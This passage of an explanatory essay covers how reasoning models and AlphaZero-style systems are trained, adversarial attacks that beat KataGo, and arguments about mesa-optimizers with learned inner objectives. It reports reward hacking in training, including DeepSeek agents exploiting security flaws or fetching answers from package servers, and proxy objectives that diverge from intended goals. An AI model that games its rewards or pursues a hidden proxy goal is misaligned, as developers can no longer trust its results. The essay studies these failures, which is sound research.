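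AlphaZero, however, learns from game results determined by the rules, and these eventually contradict a mistaken value estimate. SECToR can only test whether the model agrees with itself, so it accepts mistakes that the model makes consistently. Zhang and Parkes attribute the end of the run to accumulated errors. They also say the method is far from showing that models can teach themselves in general. Addition suits the method unusually well because one short procedure works for numbers of any length, and the script had already taught the model that procedure.

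*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* studies the same idea theoretically, modeling a written solution as a random walk between states. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connect states into dense clusters, and hard steps, such as thinking of the right theorem, are rare links between clusters. In this setting, a search that rewards the rare links reaches new clusters in fewer steps. Policy gradient training can then build this improvement into the original model, or distillation can transfer it to a smaller one. The proofs concern an idealized walk, so they apply to a real language model only to the extent that the walk describes it accurately.

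### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, in 2024. It disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, but did not explain how. In their slides *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, Rush and Ritter considered four explanations. The simplest was "guess + check", which covers STaR and its relatives, where a model generates solutions and is trained on those whose answers pass a check. The others were rewards for intermediate steps, a search in the style of AlphaZero, and training on examples of mistakes followed by corrections. Rush and Ritter noted that there was no evidence that guess and check teaches a model to plan or to correct itself.

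In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed training recipe in *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning alone to a pretrained model. This stage used no human-written solutions and no tree search, which DeepSeek had tried without success.

R1-Zero writes 16 solutions to each question, and a program scores each one by fixed rules. In mathematics, the accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if not. For programming problems, a compiler runs the code against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, goes to solutions that put the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because their correctness was hard to determine.

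The algorithm, called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each solution with the others for the same question. A solution's advantage is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is its own reward. Training raises the probability of solutions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Suppose all 16 solutions have the right format. If 4 of them are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets 3.87 and the rest get −0.26. If all are correct, or all wrong, no solution stands out and the question has no effect on this comparison.

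STaR gives a correct solution a weight of 1 and a wrong one a weight of 0. GRPO also pushes the model away from failures, and it gives extra weight to a success on a question that the model usually fails. It updates one model continuously, whereas STaR goes back to the pretrained model for each round. GRPO's full objective includes a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, a regularizer like the one Grill and colleagues found in AlphaZero's search. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still move far from its starting point over the 10,400-step run.

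GRPO has no learned value function. PPO, the algorithm used in most earlier work on language models, trains a second network to predict the reward from an unfinished solution. That network is usually about as large as the policy, and leaving it out roughly halves the memory and computation for training, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). DeepSeek adds that the reward is hard to predict during long reasoning, since the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. In a comparison on mathematics problems, PPO at its usual setting did considerably worse than GRPO. After tuning, PPO came close to GRPO with a setting that relies on the final outcome instead of the value network's predictions along the way.

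The group's mean reward partly replaces a value function, because it estimates how well the current policy does on the question as a whole. AlphaZero's v estimates the likely outcome of a half-played game, but this method has no equivalent estimate for a half-written solution. Every token in a solution therefore gets the same credit, a limitation that *PaperGym* (2026) also notes. If the model makes a mistake partway through a solution and then corrects it, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction.

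DeepSeek also avoided learned reward models at this stage because it had found that a policy under long training learns to get high scores from them without solving the task, a problem known as reward hacking. A rule that compares two numbers is harder to exploit.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The solutions also grew longer, and more of them checked earlier steps or tried a different approach, although no rule rewarded either. This partly answers the doubt about guess and check, because it shows that rewards for outcomes alone can increase self-correction. The rewards probably did not create self-correction from nothing, however. DeepSeek states that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of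 the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built the released model, R1, in several stages, and some of them closely resemble STaR:

1. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of some thousands of problems. DeepSeek kept the readable ones with correct answers, had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the results.
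2. Reinforcement learning followed, with the same kind of rewards as before and a new one for the share of words in the intended language.
3. The resulting model wrote another set of solutions. DeepSeek selected the best and fine-tuned on them together with examples of other tasks, about 800,000 in all according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).
4. A last stage of reinforcement learning combined the rules for reasoning problems with learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

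These stages make R1's base objective harder to state. R1-Zero was rewarded almost entirely for correct answers. R1 was also rewarded for consistent language and for matching human preferences, and these goals can conflict with accuracy. The language reward, for example, made the model slightly worse at solving problems. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

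### DeepSeek's training in 2026

According to *PaperGym*, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has become the dominant way to train models to reason. It also works on small models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* uses GRPO to train a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a document-search tool, without copying from a larger model.

DeepSeek's own procedure has changed most in its last stage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, each by fine-tuning and then GRPO. DeepSeek then combines more than ten of these specialists into one model by on-policy distillation. The student model writes a solution, the specialist for that subject computes its own probabilities for each next token in the solution, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the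 specialist's. DeepSeek compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, which makes training more stable than comparing only the token the student wrote. Training on visit counts in AlphaZero has a similar advantage over training on only the chosen moves.

The last stage therefore rewards the student for agreeing with the specialists, so it learns to write reasoning as they would. Correct answers matter only through what the specialists learned earlier. A specialist reads one unfinished text and predicts what comes next, whereas AlphaZero's search compares possible continuations.

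For tasks that no rule can check, DeepSeek has the model grade solutions against a written rubric and trains its grading and writing together, so the same network is both policy and evaluator. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust, though its earlier trouble with learned rewards is a reason for caution.

The September 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, went through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and then distillation from over 40 teachers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports no new training algorithm and credits essentially all of the improvement from this phase to more, better and more varied tasks, many of which models helped to build and test. Even with checkable rewards, DeepSeek frequently saw agents attempt reward hacking during training, in some cases by exploiting security flaws or getting answers from servers that supply software packages.

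DeepSeek also makes the model pay for long reasoning. Each prompt states an effort level b between 1 and 100, and a solution with ℓ tokens of reasoning loses

k(b) × ℓ / L

from its reward, up to a maximum. Here L is a fixed reference length, and k(b) falls exponentially as b rises, so at high effort long reasoning costs little. GRPO compares only solutions at the same effort level. The reward thus covers both the answer and the cost of reaching it.

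*PaperGym* describes another recent technique, on-policy self-distillation, that resembles STaR's use of hints. One copy of the model, the teacher, is given the answer. Another copy is given only the question and writes a solution, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher only supplies probabilities for the other copy's text, whereas in STaR the model that has been given the answer writes a complete solution for training to copy.

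### Producing the deliberation or skipping it

The five methods differ in where the options come from, what judges them, and what remains after training. The row for reasoning models is based on R1.

| Method | What proposes options | What evaluates them | What the network learns to copy | What runs at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy network, inside a tree search | Value network; rules for finished games | The search's visit shares | Network and tree search |
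| Expert iteration | Apprentice network, inside the expert's search | The expert, for instance by playing games to the end | The expert's choices or visit shares | Network alone or with the search |
| STaR | Language model, with a hint after a failure | Comparison with the known answer | Its own correct solutions, including the reasoning | Model writes reasoning, then answers |
| SECToR | Language model, through slow steps and direct answers | Vote, and comparison of a + b with b + a | The final answers without the steps; also single slow steps | Model answers directly |
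| Reasoning models | Language model, in groups of 16 solutions | Fixed rules; learned reward models for some tasks | No fixed target; its better solutions become more probable | Model writes reasoning, then answers |

The methods differ mainly in the fourth column. AlphaZero's visit shares leave out the lines of play behind them, and SECToR's fast answers leave out the written steps, so both networks learn to produce the result without the deliberation. With STaR and reasoning models, the model also learns to write the text between the question and the answer, so it goes through the deliberation again on each new problem.

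After training, the complete AlphaZero program still runs its hand-written search at every move, but a deployed reasoning model usually has no such component. The answer key, the test cases and the comparison between 16 attempts are used only during training. If the model compares several approaches to a new problem, it does so in its text or inside its layers, using whatever standard it learned in training.

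STaR and R1 also differ in how much deliberation the model learns to produce. The solutions STaR keeps mostly lead straight to the answer, like the worked examples, so the model trains on few abandoned attempts. R1's solutions can include dead ends because the reward depends on the final answer. Rush and Ritter describe a method called Stream of Search that includes dead ends on purpose. A program runs a tree search with backtracking and writes out the whole process as text, which is then used to train a model. The model learns to imitate the search procedure, including its mistakes, whereas AlphaZero's network learns only the search's outcome.

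A length penalty moves reasoning models part of the way back to skipping steps. At effort 25, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash writes about 40% as much as it does at effort 100, and its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks falls only from 76.3% to 67.1%. The network may be doing some of the missing steps in its layers, as SECToR's model must when it adds 29-digit numbers without writing out the steps, or many of the missing steps may have been unnecessary.

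## The view that the designed search procedure fixes the objective

On one view, AlphaZero's objective is in its hand-written search, which makes the final choice of move and maximizes what its designers set it to maximize. A related argument is that training pulls the policy towards whatever the search recommends, so designers could determine what kind of policy results by choosing the right search procedure.

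### An objective in a separate part of the program

Hubinger and colleagues discuss hard-coded optimization as a possible safeguard. In such a system, people write the search, and training supplies only the objective it uses. They suggest this might make mesa-optimizers less likely, because a network has less need for its own search when the system already includes a strong one, such as MCTS.

A designed search procedure might also bring the objective closer to what the designers intended. Ordinary reinforcement learning selects a network for its actions, so it can favour any inner objective that produces good actions in training. When the objective is a separate part of the program, designers can write it themselves or train it directly. AlphaZero's loss term (z − v)² penalizes every wrong estimate of the result, even one that leads to a good move. Suppose the search in a chess program is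 too shallow to find slow attacks on the king. A value function that exaggerated the danger of those attacks would make the program play better. Training on wins alone would favour the exaggeration, but training on prediction errors would penalize it.

Programmers can also inspect a separate value function. They can run it on any position, compare its estimate with the true result, or retrain it towards a different target. If a large network had learned to search by itself, they would first have to find which of its weights represented the objective.

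The network might still contain a second planner that runs within each pass. Training can reward such a planner, even though the hand-written search makes it less necessary during play. The loss compares the network's own outputs with the results of a search hundreds of simulations long, and a network that looked a few moves ahead in its layers could predict those results better. A separate objection is that a network like AlphaZero's may not be capable of planning in one pass.

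### Negating the values

The two-move example shows how much control a separate value function gives. The moves had values of −0.2 and +0.4, so most of the 100 simulations went to the second. If a programmer adds a minus sign, the search receives +0.2 and −0.4 instead, while the network's weights stay the same.

| | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|
| Raw policy, before and after the change | 0.70 | 0.30 |
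| Search with the original values | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Search with the negated values | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Changing one character of code reverses the program's preference. The raw policy p stays the same because the network computes it without using the altered numbers, so changing it would take more training.

The policy still has some influence on the search because it supplies the priors. Suppose training had first run for two rounds with the original values, and the network had copied the search's shares exactly each time. The policy would then give the first move only 0.02. If the programmer then negated the values, the formula from Grill and colleagues would give the first move about 0.80 after 100 simulations, but only 0.48 after 10. A short search therefore partly reflects the objective of the earlier searches that trained its policy. With no search, the program would still choose the second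 move 98% of the time.

The argument is therefore strongest for a program that searches at length before every move. It barely applies to a network that plays without search, like the Hex apprentice, or to a reasoning model with no separate search.

A full Go program with its values negated would also play the reversed game badly at first. Its value function learned from games in which both sides were trying to win, so its estimates would be unreliable when both sides were trying to lose.

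### Christiano's argument about fixed points

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, drew a different lesson from AlphaGo Zero. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and it is unclear where to get one that faithfully represents what people care about. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero as instead starting from a policy improvement operator and converging towards a fixed point, a policy that the operator returns unchanged. At that point, searching would no longer alter the network's probabilities.

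The search's shares are y(a) = λ p(a) / (α − q(a)). If the values q stay constant, a fixed point, where y equals p, requires α − q(a) = λ for every move the policy plays, so all of those moves must have the same value. In the two-move example with the original values, repeated rounds of 100 simulations and perfect copying reduce the first move's probability from 0.70 to 0.13, then 0.02, then 0.004, and the policy converges on the better second move.

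A policy that always plays the first move is also a fixed point, because this formula cannot raise a probability of zero. (The random noise that AlphaGo Zero adds to its priors helps prevent this.) The end point can therefore depend on the starting policy as well as the operator.

Christiano's proposal starts with a policy that is close to aligned, meaning roughly that it tries to do what its users want. An amplification step calls the policy many times to reach a better judgment than one call could produce. Training then teaches the policy to give that judgment directly, and the cycle repeats. If neither amplification nor training damages the policy's alignment, every later policy will be aligned too, however capable it becomes. Nobody has to write down the objective, and no part of the program has to contain it.

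Whether alignment is preserved then depends on the operator. Christiano says that MCTS aimed at a simple goal in the real world would not preserve it. A commenter on his post explained that this is because MCTS maximizes a given utility function, and if that function is slightly wrong, optimizing it strongly enough leads away from what people wanted. Christiano thinks that letting a policy "think longer" might preserve alignment. The policy could work on a question in many small steps and record its progress in a shared workspace, or divide the question into parts and answer each one.

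As another commenter pointed out, a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, so MCTS gets information that does not depend on the quality of the policy. Thinking longer lacks this outside check, because the policy consults only copies of itself. SECToR, the self-taught addition method, had this problem on a small scale, because it accepted any mistake that the model made consistently.

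### Whether the training step preserves alignment

The proposal also needs the distillation step to be safe, which a commenter called its hardest challenge. Ordinary supervised learning makes a network match its target on the training examples, but the network may behave differently on other inputs, as the maze agent did when the doors were no longer red. Even a perfectly aligned amplified policy could therefore train a misaligned network.

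Another commenter replied by pointing to an essay by Christiano on improving a system's worst-case performance. It covers adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a network misbehave and then train on them, along with formal verification and tools for inspecting a network's internals. The first commenter doubted that a system restricted to such methods could compete with unrestricted ones. The commenter guessed that an aligned system of this kind had only a 10% chance of taking no more than five times as long to build, and a 60% chance of taking no more than a hundred times as long. Christiano had written in 2017 that the chance of the basic strategy eventually working for advanced reinforcement learning agents was "perhaps as high as 50%".

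OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), by Christiano and Dario Amodei, reported the first experiments with the scheme and contrasted it with expert iteration. Expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, such as the score in Go, while iterated amplification is meant to build a signal for tasks that have none.

One of their examples is defending a computer network. No program can score the whole task and no person can judge it, but a person can divide it into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. A person can also say whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious. The AI system first learns such small tasks from people. People then use its answers to solve slightly larger tasks, and those solutions become the next training data.

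OpenAI tested this on five toy problems, using an algorithm in place of the person. In one, the system had to learn to find the shortest path between two points in a graph from single steps, such as joining two paths into a longer one. On all five, it did about as well as a system trained directly on the correct answers.

The result shows that such a loop can build up competence from small pieces. It provides little evidence about whether the loop preserves alignment, because each problem had a correct answer and the stand-in never misjudged a piece. AlphaGo Zero is limited evidence for the same reason. The rules of Go determined the winner from the first game on, so AlphaGo Zero never had to solve the problem that iterated amplification was designed for.

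### What is fixed in AlphaZero

The rules of the game determine only the results of finished games. Most of the numbers that AlphaZero's search averages come from the learned estimate v, so it would be too strong to say that AlphaZero maximizes a fixed value function.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that training does not determine how a learned model of the base objective behaves off-distribution, so hard-coded search alone cannot guarantee alignment. If v has the wrong sign in some unusual position, the effect is the same as if a programmer had negated it there, and a longer search can make the program more certain of the wrong move. Researchers have tested how often this happens in Go by training programs to find such positions.

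### Attacks on KataGo

KataGo is a very strong open-source Go program that trains much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program only to beat KataGo. They used an AlphaZero-style loop with two main changes. The adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, learning only from its own turns, and its search took the opponent's moves from KataGo's policy. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

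Wang and colleagues trained their first adversary with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The adversary led KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo was trained on. Wang and colleagues stopped this with a hand-written rule that prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result.

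Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring, and captures it because KataGo does not defend it in time. This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search. It also won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary used 600 visits.

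The adversary loses to amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo by steering the game towards positions that KataGo handles badly. Human experts have learned to copy the attack without a computer's help, and it also works against other superhuman Go programs.

More search helps KataGo, but slowly. Against the original version, without the rule about passing, the attack won about 97% of games at 4,096 visits and still won 72% at 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as much search. The search can correct a wrong estimate only when it reaches the end of the game or positions that the network evaluates correctly, and it may find the capture of the ring too late.

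These losses are more naturally described as failures of competence than as signs that KataGo acquired a different goal, since the rules still counted them as losses and the search still chose moves with high estimates. But the view tends to assume that by fixing what counts as winning, the designers also ensured that the program's choices would lead to winning in every position. The losses show that they did only the first, because the search acts on an estimate that can be badly wrong.

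The attacks also give reason to be cautious about arguments from fixed points. Wang and colleagues note that idealized forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, where no opponent can exploit either player's strategy. After the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of training on a single graphics processor, KataGo was still far from that equilibrium. Self-play can stop exposing a policy's weaknesses long before training reaches the equilibrium.

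### Defenses and new attacks

KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, began from hand-written positions containing the cyclic pattern. The retrained program defended well against the original attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against it in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

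They also tried a more thorough defense of their own, alternating over nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary, and the rest were ordinary self-play. The final version lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained against, but new attacks still beat it.

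| Defended version of KataGo | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| More hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
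| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |

The separately trained attack in the last row needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. Human players find the cyclic attacks similar and about equally easy to stop. KataGo seems to have learned to defend against particular versions of the pattern without learning what they have in common.

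In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a sequence where it then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the capture. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under the rule, the rule is written into the program, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program reached professional strength, but cyclic attacks beat it too. The network's design is therefore an unlikely cause of the vulnerability, and self-play remains a likely one. Self-play may give a program little incentive to explore weaknesses that its opponent shares.

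These experiments bear on the reply about safe distillation, which relied partly on adversarial training. Go should be a favourable case for it, since the moves are limited, the program is already superhuman and playing more safely does not conflict with winning. Adversarial training reduced the attacks' success, especially when KataGo searched for longer, but the resulting networks were not reliable against attacks they had not seen. The tests cover versions of KataGo up to May 2024, so they do not show that a better defence is impossible.

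### Searching with learned step scores

In Go, an opponent has to lead the program into positions it misjudges, but a search through written reasoning can reach its evaluator's mistakes without an opponent. The evaluator is usually a process reward model, a network trained to score the steps of an unfinished solution. The search generates several possible next steps and continues from the partial solutions with the highest scores, which can include some that the model has scored too highly.

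*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how this goes wrong by treating each score as the true value of a partial solution plus a bounded bias and random noise. Because the search picks the highest score, it favours partial solutions whose errors happen to be large and positive.

For example, suppose one partial solution can still lead to the correct answer and the others cannot. Its true value is 1 point higher than theirs, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1. If there is only one bad alternative, the search picks it 24% of the time. With 15 bad alternatives, it picks one of them 74% of the time. The evaluator is equally accurate in both cases, but it is more likely to overrate at least one alternative when there are more of them.

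A wider search can also find more good partial solutions, so it does not always make the outcome worse. Joo and Klabjan show that the outcome depends on the balance between the two effects and is least favourable when the language model rarely writes a good next step. The risk of losing the correct path also accumulates over successive steps. A search that keeps only one partial solution and has a 5% chance of losing the correct path at each step has only a 36% chance of still being on it after 20 steps. Keeping several partial solutions reduces the risk at each step, because more errors must occur together for the path to be lost, but does not remove it.

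Their experiments used two small language models and a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, they compared step-by-step selection with a simpler method that picks the highest-scoring solution after the model has finished them all. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a budget of 16 solutions, the simpler method solved 75.2% of the problems and step-by-step selection solved 72.4%. With 64 solutions, the two were almost equal, at 76.8% and 76.6%. With Phi-3.5-mini, step-by-step selection was slightly ahead at 64 solutions. Step-by-step selection uses the evaluator more often, but this brought no reliable benefit.

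Joo and Klabjan then changed the search without changing either network. An evaluator is likely to make similar mistakes on similar texts, so their version penalizes selecting texts that resemble one another. It solved 76.8% of the MATH-500 problems with 16 Qwen solutions and 78.8% with 64. They also tested the effect of adding noise to the scores on 100 of the problems. At one noise level, accuracy fell by a relative 12.7% for ordinary step-by-step selection and 1.4% for their version.

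This supports the view somewhat, since people improved the results by editing only the hand-written part of the system. But the edit helps because the learned objective is unreliable, and the search now relies less on any single score.

When AlphaZero overrates a position during training, lost games eventually correct its estimate. The process reward model in these experiments stays fixed, so nothing corrects the scores that the search exploits. But AlphaZero's corrections come only from its own games. The cyclic attacks on KataGo succeed in positions that ordinary self-play had not taught KataGo to handle.

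## The view that imitating search produces an inner optimizer

AlphaZero's policy network is trained to predict, in a single pass, what a search of 800 simulations will recommend. Some researchers expect a network trained this way to learn a search of its own. That search would need a standard for ranking its options. The network would learn this standard in its weights, so no programmer would have written it and nobody could reverse it by changing a sign in the code.

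### The argument from chess

Hubinger and colleagues noted that the best programs for chess, shogi and Go in 2019 all ran a hand-written tree search around their networks. They took this as a sign that tuning a network in advance is not enough for such games. A deep Q-network (DQN), by contrast, estimates the value of every available action in one pass and takes the action with the highest estimate. They argued that if someone managed to train a plain DQN to play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally, which would make it a mesa-optimizer.

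This is an argument by elimination. A network could choose good moves by storing them, by applying rules of thumb or by looking ahead. Chess has too many positions for storage to work, at least under the "reasonable computational constraints" that Hubinger and colleagues assume. Rules of thumb fail where one detail of the position changes the result, as the preference for corners did in tic-tac-toe, and chess is full of such positions. Erik Jenner, who studies chess networks, observed in episode *38.3* of the AXRP podcast (2024) that humans and hand-written programs of similar strength also do a lot of searching. The claim about rules of thumb is the weak point, because nobody has shown how well a very large collection of them could play.

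In 2019 a chess network that played well without external search was hypothetical. The transformer built by Ruoss and colleagues now plays fast chess at grandmaster level without a tree search, so the argument's prediction now applies to a real network. Researchers have begun to test it by examining the internals of chess networks.

In a later comment, one of the paper's five co-authors applied the argument to AlphaZero, putting its strength without search at about International Master level, one title below grandmaster. The co-author suspected that the policy network already does some searching. The network would have to do more searching to match the full program. Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, said in a podcast interview with AXRP (2021) that optimizers might also arise inside the networks of AlphaZero or MuZero if the search that programmers supplied was not the kind the task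 required.

Neither of them had looked inside the networks. Hubinger also guessed that most systems of the time did little or no internal search. For example, he thought OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, was probably a "grab bag of heuristics".

### Optimization in training and at run time

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization by how many times it halves a space of possibilities. If only one policy in 1,024 plays well enough, finding it takes 10 halvings, or 10 bits of optimization. Training can do this optimization by tuning the network's responses in advance, or the network can do it by searching once it sees the position. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes the same split in language-model systems that run a search, where the trained policy provides reusable heuristics and the search adapts them to the specific problem.

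A toy model in the 2019 paper shows when searching at run time is the better bargain. Suppose that a task comes in N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on making the network able to search, which gives the network x bits of optimization in whatever situation it meets. The rest goes into tuning, but the N kinds of situation have to share it. Training then favours the x that makes the total for each kind as large as possible:

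x* = argmax (P − f(x))/N + x,

where f(x) cannot exceed P.

The paper does not specify f. For illustration, let P = 1000 and f(x) = x², so that each additional bit of search increases f by more than the one before.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best x | Bits of tuning per kind | Total bits per kind | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 20 |
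| 1000 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 1 |

A small increase in x adds that much optimization in every situation and reduces tuning by 2x/N times as much, so more search helps until x = N/2. With 10 kinds of situation, the best x is 5 bits, and tuning still provides 95% of the optimization. With 1,000 kinds, the best x would be 500 bits, but search uses up the whole budget at √1000, or about 31.6 bits, leaving nothing for tuning. Essentially all of the optimization then happens at run time.

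Hubinger and colleagues assume in their model that f is the same for every N, meaning that the difficulty of learning to search barely depends on the environment. They justify this by describing optimization as a general algorithm that looks the same everywhere. They accept that the difficulty will vary somewhat, but say the model holds as long as environments differ mainly in how much optimization they need rather than in how hard optimizing is.

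Critics reject this assumption. One critic pointed out that finding the longest path through a graph is easy if the graph has no loops and hard in general, so an efficient searcher must know about the structure of its problem. Another argued that search carries over to new situations only if the searcher can tell what its options are, what they lead to and how good the results would be.

The objection changes the numbers a good deal. Suppose f(x), the part of the budget that x bits of search use up, grows in proportion to N. For example, f(x) = Nx²/10 equals the original function at N = 10. The best x then stays at 5 up to N = 400, where the budget runs out. At N = 1000 the budget allows only 3.2 bits of search instead of 31.6. Search is still a better use of the budget than tuning alone, which gives 1 bit, but it produces a weak optimizer where the original model predicts a strong one.

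AlphaZero gives some support to both sides. Much the same search code plays chess, shogi and Go, which fits the assumption. But the code needs a separate network for each game to play well, and it gets the legal moves and their results from the rules. A network that searched internally would have to learn all of this in its weights.

The model also assumes that the N situations have nothing in common. But chess positions share patterns, and a player who has learned to spot a fork can use that skill in millions of them. N is astronomically large for chess if it counts exact positions, but it might be small enough for tuning to achieve a lot if it counts patterns. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of N is vague for this reason.

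### Compression

The compression argument can apply even when the task hardly varies. Training tends to favour simple networks, partly because designers penalize large weights and partly because neural networks seem to fit simple functions more easily. A search can be a short description of a complicated policy. Suppose training contains a single maze with 10,000 two-way junctions along the route. Listing the turns takes 10,000 bits, while a general path-finding program might take 3,000 and would also solve every other maze. A strong enough preference for short descriptions could therefore produce a network that searches, even if it was trained on only one maze. If a task has no structure, as when a network has to learn random labels, a search can't shorten the description.

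Hubinger told AXRP that a lookup table is fast but enormous, whereas an optimizer with the same behavior is compact but slow. That slowness is the main problem with the argument from description length, which ignores running time. A 2022 essay, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argues that training adjusts the numbers in a computation whose steps and memory are fixed in advance, and that within those limits a search uses capacity that could have gone to a better policy. According to the essay, networks are still likely to learn search where there are few regularities to exploit, as in randomized mazes.

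It is also unclear how short a search algorithm is when written as network weights. Hubinger guessed that it was not hard to express, particularly in a network with many layers, but said he did not know.

Gradient descent also has to build the search through small improvements, and Hubinger and colleagues note that much of the machinery may have to be in place before the search helps at all. Training a network to predict the share of visits a tree search gives each move probably makes this easier. A network that accounts for an opponent's strongest reply can predict these shares a little better than one that ignores replies, and one that also accounts for the answer to that reply can do better again.

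### Memory for intermediate results

Searching requires a record of what has been tried, so Hubinger and colleagues expect mesa-optimizers to arise more easily in networks that can save intermediate results and return to them. A recurrent network can do both by passing activations from one time step to the next. This also gives the network more time to compute.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The paper identifies an internal planning process and something like a learned value function, and presents the network as a mesa-optimizer that pursues a goal. The memory argument predicts a mesa-optimizer in this kind of network. The network fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition less exactly, because they require an objective that the system represents explicitly, and the network's preference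 for shorter paths is implicit in how its planning unfolds.

AlphaZero's network has no such memory. It receives the board and some recent positions, but none of its own earlier calculations, so any look-ahead inside it would have to start over on every pass.

### Why the inner objective could differ

Even if training produces a search, it does not choose the search's objective directly. Hubinger and colleagues express this in two lines:

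θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)],

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, π_θ for the policy they produce, O_base for the base objective and O_mesa for the mesa-objective. In the first line, training chooses the weights by how well their policy scores on the base objective. In the second line, the network chooses that policy by its own objective; this assumes, for simplicity, that it does so perfectly. O_mesa does not appear in the first line, so any inner objective that leads to the right outputs will do.

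Suppose that in training, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns on the lamp, and the reward depends only on the lamp. An agent whose goal is light and an agent whose goal is pressing buttons will both press the button as often as they can, so training provides no way to distinguish them. A careful observer could use the ten-second delay to work out that the reward comes from the lamp, but training evaluates only what the agent does.

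Distillation from a tree search provides somewhat more information for training. In the two-move example, the visit shares of 0.13 and 0.87 reflect how much better the second move is, not only that it is better. An inner objective that ranked moves correctly but misjudged the differences between them would tend to miss such targets. Such targets therefore narrow the range of objectives that fit, but only in the positions that training includes.

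Another reason to expect a difference is that proxies save computation. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes. Humans mostly care about food, company and avoiding pain, which were correlated with reproductive success in the environment where humans evolved. Because children dislike pain, they don't have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce their chances of reproducing twenty years later, as they would if they cared only about spreading their genes. Evolution has in effect done that calculation in advance. Training could similarly give a network an objective that is easy to evaluate and usually leads to reward.

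The benefit lasts only as long as pursuing the proxy also increases the reward. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well in training, but then finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

In chess, a short internal search would almost never reach checkmate, so it would have to score unfinished positions by a proxy, perhaps king safety or the number of pieces left. AlphaZero's hand-written search also has to score unfinished positions, but training corrects its value estimate v directly, whereas a score inside the policy's layers would have no training target of its own.

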